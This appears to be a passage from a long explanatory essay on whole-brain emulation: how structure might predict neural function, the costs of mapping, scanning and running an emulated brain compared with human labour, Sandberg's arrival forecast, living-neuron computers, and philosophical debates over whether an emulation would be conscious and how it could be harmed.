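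Researchers would still need rules for inferring function from structure. They hope to learn these rules from small animals, in which they can both record and map most of the brain, and then apply them to larger animals. In 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues showed that structure can sometimes reveal much about function. They used the wiring of the fruit fly's visual system to model about 45,000 of its neurons, and gave all neurons of the same type the same properties, which greatly reduced the number of unknowns. They then trained the model to detect motion in film clips. It reproduced known features of the fly's cells, such as which directions of motion they respond to, without being fitted to recordings of neurons.

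This method works only if modellers know what a circuit is for, and Lee objected that nobody knows this for most regions of the human brain. Rules learned from small animals may also not apply to the human brain. For example, many of the worm's neurons don't spike. Schons calls inferring activity from structure speculative, though promising. He also expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people, so they wouldn't reproduce any particular person.

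Perturbation experiments, in which researchers switch neurons on or off and measure the effects, reduce the ambiguity more directly. In the example with three neurons, silencing A once would show which of the three models is right. A fruit fly has about 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons, far too many to test one by one. Only about 0.01 percent of them, or about two million, are connected by synapses, so Pospisil and colleagues proposed testing just those. This assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, and the results from the worm are a reason to doubt that.

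Although researchers can't switch individual neurons on and off in a living person's brain, they can keep slices of tissue removed during brain surgery alive, inject current into single cells and measure how they respond. These experiments could supply rules for how human cell types behave, but not for connections that run outside the slice.

Researchers could still check an emulation of a large brain against a small sample of neurons. If it got one neuron in ten wrong, comparing 100 randomly chosen neurons with recordings would almost certainly expose the problem. If it got only one in 100 wrong, the same check would miss every faulty neuron 37 percent of the time. Real samples aren't random, because a probe records only the neurons along its path. If the errors were all in another part of the brain, the probe would miss them however many neurons it recorded.

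## Whether living brains are costly enough to replace

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which would cost about a fifth of a cent per hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. An hour of a trained person's work costs far more, because the person also needs food, housing and years of schooling. Suppose someone's upbringing and education cost $400,000 and they work 80,000 hours in their life. Each working hour then has to cover $5 of that cost. If they also spend $60,000 a year on living and work 2,000 hours a year, each hour has to cover another $30.

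If an hour of a person's time costs $50, the electricity to run an emulation for an hour would cost less than that unless the emulation used at least 25,000 times as much energy as a brain. But electricity is only a small part of what an emulation would cost.

### The break-even condition

An emulation that works as well as a person is cheaper to employ if

F / (n × h) + c < w

F is the fixed cost of building the emulation, n is the number of copies, and h is the number of hours each copy works. One hour of brain time costs c to run, and a human hour costs w.

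For example, if F is $100 billion and a million copies work 100,000 hours each, the fixed cost is $1 per hour. If only one copy worked 100,000 hours, the fixed cost would be $1 million per hour. If the million copies ran without a break, they would finish in a little over 11 years, and borrowing the money at five percent would raise the $1 to about $1.34.

If an hour of emulation (c) costs more than an hour of a person's work (w), every extra hour loses money, so making more copies can't help. If it costs less, the emulation pays for itself after F / (w − c) hours, where F is the upfront cost. With F at $100 billion, w at $50 and c at $10, that is 2.5 billion hours, or 25,000 copies working 100,000 hours each.

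The condition treats w as fixed, but a million copies of one accountant would push down accountants' wages. The copies would also have the same gaps in knowledge and make many of the same mistakes, so the millionth would be worth less than the first.

Unlike an employee, a copy can be restarted from a saved state. *The Impact of Running People on Computers* (2013) suggests saving a person's state when they are at their most creative, then restarting from it for each new problem. The employer would get the person's best hour every time and wouldn't pay for sleep or holidays. This works for self-contained problems, but a copy that restarts every hour can't build up knowledge of a longer project.

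### What it costs to map a brain

The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron to about $100, but these figures come from worms, flies and young fish. Mammals' neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes. Software traces them through stacks of images but sometimes splits one neuron in two or joins two together, and people have to find and correct these errors. Pyramidal cells are among the hardest to trace, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreading the nearby branches of one in a mouse's cortex takes about 40 hours, which costs $400 at a wage of $10 an hour.

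Estimates of the cost of proofreading a whole mouse brain vary widely. Zanichelli and colleagues put it at "upwards of" $1 billion. According to Schons, a 2023 report by the British research charity Wellcome put it at $7 billion to $21 billion, with another $200 million to $300 million for imaging. Part of the difference may be wages. Wellcome estimates that the proofreading might take about 100,000 person-years, which would cost $2 billion at $10 an hour. Its own range works out to $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year.

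The cheapest way to lower F is therefore to need fewer proofreaders. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) describes PRISM, a method that Payne's non-profit, E11 Bio, is developing. Each neuron makes its own random combination of 18 marker proteins, and software uses that combination to recognise pieces of the same cell. Payne expects PRISM and cheaper microscopes to make mapping a mouse brain at least 100 times cheaper, and thinks later maps might cost tens of millions of dollars each. Schons thinks a first map could take about five years and $100 million.

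These are forecasts, and Payne's are about a method he is developing himself. Eighteen proteins allow 262,144 combinations, so in a mouse brain with 70 million neurons, about 270 neurons would share each combination. Payne plans to increase the number of combinations to millions or billions. Getting the genes for the proteins into the neurons may be harder. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a virus that reaches only 5 to 20 percent of the brain's cells when injected into the bloodstream. For a human emulation, doctors would have to deliver the genes while the person was alive, because dead cells don't make proteins.

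Better tracing software avoids that problem. Google's PATHFINDER reportedly makes proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images, and Schons gives its speed as 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. If each hour of proofreading requires one person paid $10, a mouse brain would cost about $75 million. A human brain is about 1.2 × 10^15 cubic microns, so proofreading it would take 18 billion hours and cost $180 billion.

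### Scanning a human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes would need about four years to image a mouse brain, or 80 machine-years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so imaging one would take 192,000 machine-years, or 38,400 microscopes running for five years. Zanichelli and colleagues put the price of an advanced microscope at $0.5 million to $10 million, with about as much again for three to five years of maintenance. Buying and maintaining all the microscopes would therefore cost between $38 billion and $770 billion.

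Cheaper microscopes don't necessarily make imaging a whole brain cheaper. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) considers a microscope that costs $250,000 and images 0.0278 cubic millimetres a month. For $100 million, a laboratory could buy 400 of them, which would image a mouse brain in 3.75 years but take about 9,000 years to image a human brain. Imaging a human brain in five years would take about 720,000 microscopes, which would cost $180 billion.

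The $100 billion in the first example is therefore a fairly optimistic figure for the images alone, and it excludes storage. Payne says that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. At the same price per cubic millimetre, storing those of a human brain would cost $2.4 trillion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that compression can shrink such images 128-fold without harming the tracing, which would cut the cost to about $19 billion.

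Even if the fixed cost were $1 trillion, spreading it across a million copies would add only $10 to the cost of each hour a copy works. Someone who wanted a single emulation of themselves would have to pay the whole trillion, or at least the part that can't be shared. Researchers need to discover how each type of neuron behaves only once, but they have to map each person's wiring separately.

### What it costs to run an emulation

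If an emulation runs on rented chips,

c = number of chips × rent per chip-hour × slowdown factor

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median rent of $1.60 an hour in November 2026 for a group of chips that includes Nvidia's H100. The H100's peak of about 10^15 operations per second applies only to matrix multiplication. For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is closer to what neuron models need, Nvidia rates the chip at about 6.7 × 10^13. The table shows what it would cost to emulate a brain in real time for an hour at three of the roadmap's levels of detail, if the chips reached these speeds.

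| FLOPS | Level of detail | Cost per hour at peak speed | Cost per hour with ordinary arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | Groups of neurons | $1.60 | $24 |
| 10^18 | Spiking neurons | $1,600 | $24,000 |
| 10^22 | Compartments | $16 million | $240 million |

If w is $50, an employer can afford about 31 chips, which provide 3 × 10^16 FLOPS at peak speed or 2 × 10^15 with ordinary arithmetic. Emulation therefore stops being cheaper than a human worker well before it is detailed enough to include individual spiking neurons. Emulating compartments still costs at least $1.6 million an hour, even with the roadmap's figure corrected down to 10^21 FLOPS.

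The comparison also depends on the rental price. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists prepaid H100s from Amazon at $5.97 an hour each. At that price, even the 10^15 model would cost $89 an hour with ordinary arithmetic, more than the worker.

The model of spiking neurons would use about $100 of electricity an hour at peak efficiency, while its chips would cost $1,600 to rent.

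Real simulations have cost far more than the figures in the table. The GPUs in Lu and colleagues' human-scale simulation were older chips with only 16 gigabytes of memory each, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and Sarı gives a median rental price of $1.06 an hour for older chips. If Lu and colleagues had rented their 14,012 GPUs at that price, simulating an hour of brain time at their best speed would have cost about $965,000. Their model could not have done a person's job, because its synapses were random.

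### Why running slowly may not save money

One way to spend less on an emulation is to run it more slowly. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains Hanson's reasoning about this. An emulation that runs at half speed needs about half as much computing power, but it needs as much memory as before. If v is its speed compared with a brain's, A is the cost of the computing for one hour of thought and M is the cost of keeping its memory for an hour, then

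cost per hour on the clock = A × v + M
cost per hour of thought = A + M / v

Running an emulation more slowly reduces its cost until memory accounts for most of what remains. From the prices of computers and storage, Hanson estimated that the slowest worthwhile speed was between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of a brain's speed. His middle estimate was a ten-billionth. At that speed, an emulation started at the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year by now.

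This might suit someone who wants to live to see the distant future cheaply. But an employer pays for thought, so the second cost matters more to them, and slowing down raises it.

Memory is already the larger problem on present chips. Schons estimates that a simple human-scale model would need one to three petabytes, which would fill 12,500 to 37,500 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. At $1.60 an hour per chip, they would cost $20,000 to $60,000 for each hour of real time, however little arithmetic they did. Even the cheapest case would have to run more than 400 times faster than the brain to cost less than $50 per hour of thought. Lu and colleagues' simulation ran 65 times slower than the brain.

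Cheaper chips would help, but rents don't always fall. Sarı's median for the group that includes the H100 was $1.35 in October 2024 and rose 19 percent over about the next two years. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40 percent rise in H100 rents and attributes it to demand from AI companies. Emulations would have to compete with AI for chips, and probably for work. If an AI program can do a job for $5 an hour, then w for that job is $5, whatever a person would charge.

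### Sandberg's forecast and Hanson's objection

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate when a human emulation would become affordable. He assumed that it needs computing power, a scanning method and enough neuroscience to turn a scan into a working model, so

arrival date = the latest of (hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

He didn't know these dates, so he drew them at random from ranges he thought reasonable and repeated this for 100,000 imagined futures. The emulation's level of detail varied around that of detailed models of neurons' electrical behaviour, and the computing budget ranged from $1 million to $1 billion. He assumed that serious research on scanning would begin within the next 30 years and take about ten years to succeed, while the time needed for neuroscience varied more widely. He fitted S-shaped curves to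 past hardware data, so that progress in computing per dollar eventually levelled off.

Early versions of the paper gave a median arrival date of 2059, with a quarter of the dates before 2047 and a quarter after 2074. Version 1.2 used different data on computers and moved the median to 2064 and the quartiles to 2053 and 2080.

All these dates leave out the futures in which emulation never arrives. With the older data, computers never became good enough in 51 percent of the futures, so only about a quarter of all futures had an emulation by 2059. With the newer data, that share was 20 percent, and about 40 percent of all futures had an emulation by 2064. Sandberg warned against taking the failure rate as a serious estimate.

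Hanson praised the attempt but objected to the S-shaped curve. In the version he read, the cost of computing levelled off by about 2040 and never fell further. He accepted that progress might slow, but found it very implausible that growing a brain in a womb would always be cheaper than making an equivalent device in a factory, since evolution had probably not found the cheapest possible design. He also thought that a fixed cap on the budget implied an end to economic growth.

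When Sandberg removed the floor and used a plain exponential curve, the median moved more than 50 years later, to 2115. The exponential followed the long-run trend in computing, which was slower than the trend since 2000, so removing the floor made emulation more likely eventually but also later. The forecast therefore depended more on which years of computer history he fitted than on whether progress ever stops.

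Spending since then supports Hanson's point about budgets. AI companies have built clusters of 100,000 H100s, and renting that many for a year at Sarı's price would cost $1.4 billion, more than Sandberg's largest budget. It is too early to judge the floor, because the curves weren't expected to flatten until around 2040.

Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 percent of the futures in version 1.2. For a simple model of spiking neurons, it may now be closer than the other two requirements. Sandberg's largest budget would cover renting about 71,000 H100s for a year, with a peak of 7 × 10^19 FLOPS and 5.7 petabytes of memory. In theory, this is more than such a model needs, though moving the data would still slow the model down. Nobody has yet mapped even a mouse's brain, or knows how to turn a complete map into a faithful model.

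### Experiments on living subjects

Researchers may be willing to pay more for an hour of emulation than an employer would, because experiments on living subjects are expensive and people vary widely. *The Impact of Running People on Computers* proposes trials whose treatment and control groups are copies of the same person.

A standard rule of thumb for the size of a trial shows how much this could save:

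subjects per group ≈ 16 × (spread between subjects / effect of the treatment)²

Suppose a six-week treatment lowers people's anxiety scores by 3 points, and scores have a standard deviation of 15. The trial needs 400 people per group and, at $10,000 per person, costs $8 million. If the scores of copies of one person have a standard deviation of only 3 after six weeks, 16 copies per group are enough. The 32 copies would run for about 32,000 hours, so the emulated trial is cheaper if c is below about $250. That limit is five times what the employer could afford, but far below the $1,600 for a model of spiking neurons.

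The emulated trial would also show only how the treatment affects one person. Finding out how it affects people in general would require scanning many brains. The emulation would have to include whatever the treatment acts on. These figures leave out any harm to the copies, half of whom would spend six weeks anxious and untreated.

Emulation is less likely to save money on animal experiments because animals cost less. The 2,000 one-second runs of an emulated mouse described earlier would use about $49,000 of electricity. If a trained mouse costs a laboratory $5,000, including equipment and staff, and completes 500 trials, four mice could do 2,000 trials for $20,000. The emulation would be worth the extra money only if researchers needed every run to start from the same state.

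### Computers made of living neurons

Some companies sell computers that run on living neurons instead of simulating them. The Australian company Cortical Labs makes a box called the CL1, in which about 800,000 human neurons, grown from stem cells, live on a chip that stimulates them and records their spikes. When the company launched the CL1 in 2025, it priced the box at about $35,000 and said the cells could live for up to six months. It also said a rack of 30 boxes used 850 to 1,000 watts.

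Each box uses about 30 watts by the company's own figures, more than a whole human brain. That is about 160,000 times as much power per neuron, presumably because most of it goes to the electronics and to keeping the cells alive. Matching the number of neurons in a human brain would take about 107,000 boxes, which would cost $3.8 billion and draw more than three megawatts. The Swiss company FinalSpark, which rents out remote access to clumps of living neurons, claims that living processors use a million times less power than digital ones. Whether that is true of a working system depends on whether the total includes the power used by the pumps, incubators and computers around the cells.

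Cultured neurons also lack the main economic advantage of an emulation. They start without anyone's memories or skills, so a buyer has to train them. In 2022, the researchers behind the CL1 reported teaching a culture to play a simple version of the video game Pong. Nobody can copy what one culture has learned into another, so when the cells die, the buyer has to train new ones from scratch.

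## Whether an emulation can stand in for a conscious brain

Comparing the price of an emulation with that of a brain makes sense only if both give the buyer the same thing. An emulation that satisfies an employer paying for an hour of accounting could be worthless to a dying person paying to go on living.

### What four kinds of buyer need

Predicting behaviour requires the least, because only the program's outputs have to be right. A company that wants to know which of two contracts a customer would choose can use any simulation that predicts the choice correctly, whatever happens inside it. The company can check the predictions against the customer's real choices.

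An employer also buys outputs, but needs them to be good rather than faithful to a particular person. An emulated accountant who makes fewer mistakes than the original predicts the original's work less accurately but does the job better.

Researchers need an emulation to reproduce the brain's internal steps as well as its behavior, at the level of detail they are studying. Even some pain research could use an emulation that isn't conscious. Doctors testing a painkiller, for example, rely on what patients say and do. An accurate emulation would give the same answers whether or not it felt anything, so it could predict the result of the trial.

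Someone who wants to continue their own life by being emulated needs the emulation to be conscious, and its behaviour can't show whether it is. An accurate emulation will say it is conscious either way, because the original person would have said so.

Even a conscious emulation might not be the person who was scanned. A company could start two emulations from one scan, and both would remember the customer's childhood. They can't both be the customer, since they are two people who will soon have different memories. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought being copied this way could be about as good as ordinary survival, even if neither copy is strictly the same person. A customer who disagrees has little reason to pay for either emulation.

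### Functionalists and their critics

In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar orders theories of mind by how much they require of a system. Behaviourists require only that it be disposed to behave in the right ways. Input-output functionalists require that the signals leaving its brain depend in the right way on the signals coming in. Mainstream functionalists, whose view Pelczar calls dominant, also require the right organisation between input and output, down to how individual neurons affect one another, though anything may implement it. The strictest view requires a living organism.

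The two kinds of functionalist disagree about a thought experiment called Blockhead. A computer replaces a person's brain and controls the body by radio. It looks up the current state of the senses in a giant spreadsheet, sends the muscles the signal listed beside it, and then opens the next sheet listed in that row. The sheets happen to contain exactly what the person would have done. Mainstream functionalists say Blockhead has no mind, because nothing in it resembles thinking. Pelczar argues that internal wiring doesn't matter, so Blockhead has the same mind as the person.

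Nobody could build a full Blockhead. Even if the senses delivered only 100 bits every tenth of a second, there would be about 10^18,000 possible sequences of input in one minute. But programmers often use smaller tables of stored results, so the disagreement has practical consequences.

The philosopher David Chalmers offers a well-known argument for functionalism. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that send the same signals. The person behaves as before and insists that nothing has changed. If chips can't support consciousness, then the person's consciousness either fades without the person noticing or vanishes when the surgeons replace one particular neuron. Chalmers finds both implausible. Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that a perfect substitute for a neuron would have to be more like a duplicate of it, which ordinary electronics could not provide.

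John Searle, a well-known critic of functionalism, imagined a man operating valves in a network of water pipes. The water flows in the same pattern as signals in a Chinese speaker's brain, and the system produces the right answers in Chinese. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, a brain produces a mind through its particular causal powers, and a computer simulating a brain doesn't think, just as a computer simulating a storm doesn't get wet.

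Searle argues that simulating a brain no more produces a mind than simulating a storm makes anything wet. This comparison assumes what he needs to prove, because some simulations do what the original does, as when a simulated calculator produces real sums. The disagreement is about whether a simulated brain could have a mind in the same way that a simulated calculator can add.

More recent critics point to specific features of biology. Ned Block notes that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information mainly by converting electrical signals into chemical ones and back. Eric Mandelbaum makes a similar suggestion, reported in Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), and adds that if this conversion gives rise to consciousness, an emulation may have to copy the brain in much finer detail than supporters of emulation expect. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence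 and biological naturalism*, thinks artificial consciousness is unlikely along current lines of development but more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

The price depends on which of these views is right. If consciousness depends on how proteins interact inside each neuron, an emulation might need the roadmap's 10^26 FLOPS rather than 10^18. If it depends on living tissue, no amount of computing will be enough, because even a program that tracks every molecule isn't living tissue.

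### Sharing mathematics and sharing causes

Brinz (2026), in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, makes Searle's distinction more exact. In his account, a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with its target. A duplicate also shares the target's relevant measurable properties and the relevant causal processes that change them.

His example is a model of a forest fire. Each cell of a grid is empty, holds a tree or holds a burning tree, and a tree catches fire if a neighbour is burning. A laptop can simulate this with patterns of electric charge. Students could instead put candles on a chessboard and light them by hand according to the rules. The candles really burn, but the students spread the fire. If they arrange matches so that each one lights the next, heat spreads the fire, and the board duplicates the forest fire in the respects this model describes.

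Brinz then takes a 2008 model of a mammal's brain, with a million neurons and half a billion synapses, and derives six criteria for duplicating what it describes:

1. It contains vast numbers of parts with the measurable properties of neurons and synapses, such as the right voltages and currents.
2. The neuron-like parts produce spikes.
3. The movement of ions drives their activity.
4. Dopamine and enzymes act on the synapse-like parts.
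5. The synapse-like parts change over both short and long periods.
6. All these parts connect to one another in the right way.

Existing devices seem to meet each criterion except perhaps the last, but different devices meet different criteria. An ordinary computer running an emulation meets almost none of them. It usually stores a number in 32 capacitors, each charged or empty. In the standard floating-point format, the number 1 takes seven charged capacitors, 2 takes one and 4 takes two, so doubling an emulated voltage does not generally double any physical quantity in the memory.

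Brinz relaxes the criteria for someone who wants to duplicate only the brain's computations. The parts can be made of anything, but some physical quantity must still rise and fall in proportion to each variable. Analog chips could do this for simple models. TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi chips are digital, so much of the brain-like hardware that might make emulation cheaper would not meet even the relaxed criteria.

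What counts as a duplicate depends on the purpose, so the six criteria don't show what consciousness needs. Brinz counts an artificial heart made of metal and ceramics as a duplicate because it pumps blood. A heart printed from human tissue duplicates the anatomy but can't pump. Someone who thinks consciousness requires moving ions has to show that the ions matter as pumping matters to a patient, which Brinz doesn't claim to have done.

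In *Are We Sims?*, Beisbart (2014) raises a problem for the view that an emulated brain would be conscious, even if consciousness doesn't depend on what a brain is made of. A computer can predict a brain if its overall states correspond, in the right order, to the brain's overall states, even if its parts don't affect one another as neurons do. The number representing a neuron can move around in memory, and the stored program takes part in every change although nothing in the brain corresponds to it. Beisbart adds that a computer simulating a brain is physically much like one simulating a galaxy, so it would be strange if only the first were conscious. He excludes machines wired like a brain, which might resemble one closely enough.

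A mainstream functionalist can reply that an emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal steps as well as its overall states. Changing the stored voltage of one emulated neuron changes the voltages of the neurons it connects to, as it would in the brain, wherever the computer stores them. Beisbart would answer that a set of memory cells that belong together only under some decoding rule isn't a natural part of the machine. No experiment on the emulation's behaviour could settle the disagreement, because both sides expect the same behaviour.

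### Whether a high energy bill counts against a mind

Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, argues that the cost of running a mind is itself evidence against substrate independence, the view that a mind doesn't need any particular kind of matter. His argument has four steps:

1. Real information processing depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on the material that uses it.
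3. Information processing therefore depends on the material.
4. Substrate independence is therefore false.

He uses "A depends on B" to mean that changes in B cause important changes in A. He concedes that the argument isn't strictly deductive, because dependence may not carry over from one step to the next.

The argument from energy use against functionalism has a serious gap. Functionalists claim only that thinking is possible in more than one material, so they can accept that it takes more energy in some materials than in others. Similarly, two laptops made of different materials may use very different amounts of power to produce the same text.

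Thagard cites an estimate that an artificial network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on ordinary computers. That is 25 million times the brain's power and would cost about $50,000 an hour. That expense is a good reason not to build the network, but it isn't evidence that the network would have no mind. If engineers moved an emulation to chips 50 times more efficient, it would use less power but run every step of the same program, so it would be odd if the move gave it a mind.

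His argument about speed is better. An animal that takes too long to recognise a predator gets eaten, so a slow brain can't do a fast brain's job. An emulation that runs 65 times slower than real time therefore can't do any work that involves talking to people. But if its surroundings are also simulated, they slow down with it, and it has no way to notice the delay.

The brain's energy efficiency could still be indirect evidence that its thinking is mixed up with its chemistry. *Is the mind a program?*, a post on LessWrong, points out that keeping software separate from hardware wastes energy, and that evolution uses whatever physical processes are available. If the brain is efficient partly because its thinking and chemistry are mixed in this way, Hanson is wrong to expect its signals to be well insulated, and an emulation will need more detail. A functionalist can accept this too, and use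 the extra computing power that the detail requires.

### Steps that the computer never takes

Functionalists who think a computer can have a mind by taking the right steps still have to say which steps it may skip. The computer scientist John Regehr describes the problem in *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*

Compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, often merge or remove steps that don't affect the results. A simulated person couldn't notice, since noticing would change the results. Hashlife, a program for the Game of Life, goes further. It stores how each square of cells developed and reuses the result when the same square appears again, so parts of the grid jump many steps ahead. If a pattern contained a conscious being, it isn't clear whether the being would experience the skipped steps. If a programmer could prove how a simulated world ends, the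 computer could write down the final state at once. Regehr thinks this differs from Hashlife only in degree.

The methods that make brain emulation cheaper raise the same problem. The savings in the table are rough and apply to different kinds of model, so they can't simply be multiplied together.

| Shortcut | Possible saving | What the computer no longer calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Work out a synapse's fading only when a spike arrives | up to 10,000 times fewer synapse updates | its strength between spikes |
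| Replace a neuron's compartments with a small learned model | over 1,000 times fewer operations | voltages along the branches |
| Average about 1,000 neurons together | about 1,000 times fewer operations | single neurons and their spikes |
| Reuse a stored result | nearly the whole run | everything between the start and the result |

Pelczar could accept all four, as long as the outputs stayed the same. A mainstream functionalist who thinks the organisation of whole neurons matters, but not the detail inside them, could accept the first two but would probably reject the other two. Someone who thinks the branches matter would also reject the second.

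An employer can save money by reusing an emulated worker's stored answers. If a copy restarts from the same saved state, with the same question and the same random numbers, it will give the same answer, so there is no need to run it again. But suppose an emulated person pays to relive a favourite afternoon. The company could skip the afternoon and load the state the person was in when it ended. That state includes the memories, so the person would remember enjoying the afternoon and thank the company, even though the company never reran it.

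A company selling continued life would be similarly tempted to switch from a model of spiking neurons to a cheaper model of averaged groups of neurons, if the cheaper one could reproduce a customer's behaviour. No one would complain, because neither the customer's family nor the emulation could tell whether anything had been lost.

There may be no exact point at which experience disappears. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* suggests that things that differ only trivially deserve similar concern, so concern could decline gradually as shortcuts accumulate. This avoids a sudden cut-off but doesn't tell a buyer how much of an afternoon's experience a given emulation preserves.

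Regehr prefers a more radical answer, that every mathematically describable world already exists, so running a simulation makes no difference to the beings in it. One of his readers objected that this doesn't address whether a particular simulation is conscious. Regehr's view would also make it pointless to pay for an emulation to go on living.

Some methods may add experiences instead of removing them. Time Warp, a way of sharing a simulation among many processors, lets each processor run ahead without waiting for the others. When a late message shows that a processor went wrong, the processor goes back and repeats the work. Regehr points out that a simulated person could suffer the same injury twice, though they would remember it only once.

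### The harm to emulations

Emulated animals could replace real ones in experiments, but this would remove the harm only if emulations can't suffer. Since nobody can tell whether an emulation feels anything, Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy, under which researchers should assume that it could have the same mental properties as the original animal and treat it accordingly. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes his example that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's tail.

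He also suggests ways to reduce the harm, such as virtual painkillers. Gizmodo reports that he asks whether human emulations would have a right to run in real time, so they could take part in ordinary society. An emulation running at the speed of Lu and colleagues' simulation would be too slow for that.

Emulation could even increase the harm if copies are cheap enough that laboratories run many more tests. Suppose a laboratory replaces a painful test on 100 mice with 2,000 runs of an emulated mouse. If the chance that the emulation suffers as a mouse does is above five percent, the expected number of suffering subjects rises.

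Emulation could also reduce the harm without removing it. In the anxiety trial described earlier, 16 untreated copies would replace 400 untreated people. Even if each copy suffered as much as a person, far fewer subjects would spend six weeks anxious. But the people would have been anxious anyway and could refuse to take part, whereas the researchers would have created the copies for the trial.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a ban on research into artificial consciousness because it could cause enormous suffering that nobody detects. Sandberg worries that anyone with access to the computer running an emulation could erase it, change it or copy it illegally.

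Chomanski replies that this vulnerability is mainly a problem for institutions to solve and doesn't rule out creating emulations. He imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child, but the man who accepts also receives a device that can alter the child's mind or kill the child. Accepting would be fine in a world where everyone reliably acts justly, but wrong in a world of sadists. Real people are somewhere in between, so whether creating emulations is acceptable depends on what stops others from abusing them. He expects competing institutions to protect emulations better than a single central authority would.

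By Chomanski's definition, someone is less vulnerable if several independent suppliers can provide what they need, so competition might make an emulation safer if it could move to another company's computers. Sending its one to three petabytes over a 100-gigabit link would take about one to three days, and the current host would have to allow it. Chomanski assumes for the sake of argument that people can limit emulations' suffering and find out when it occurs. If they can't, competition offers little protection, because a host could edit an emulation so that it never asked to leave.
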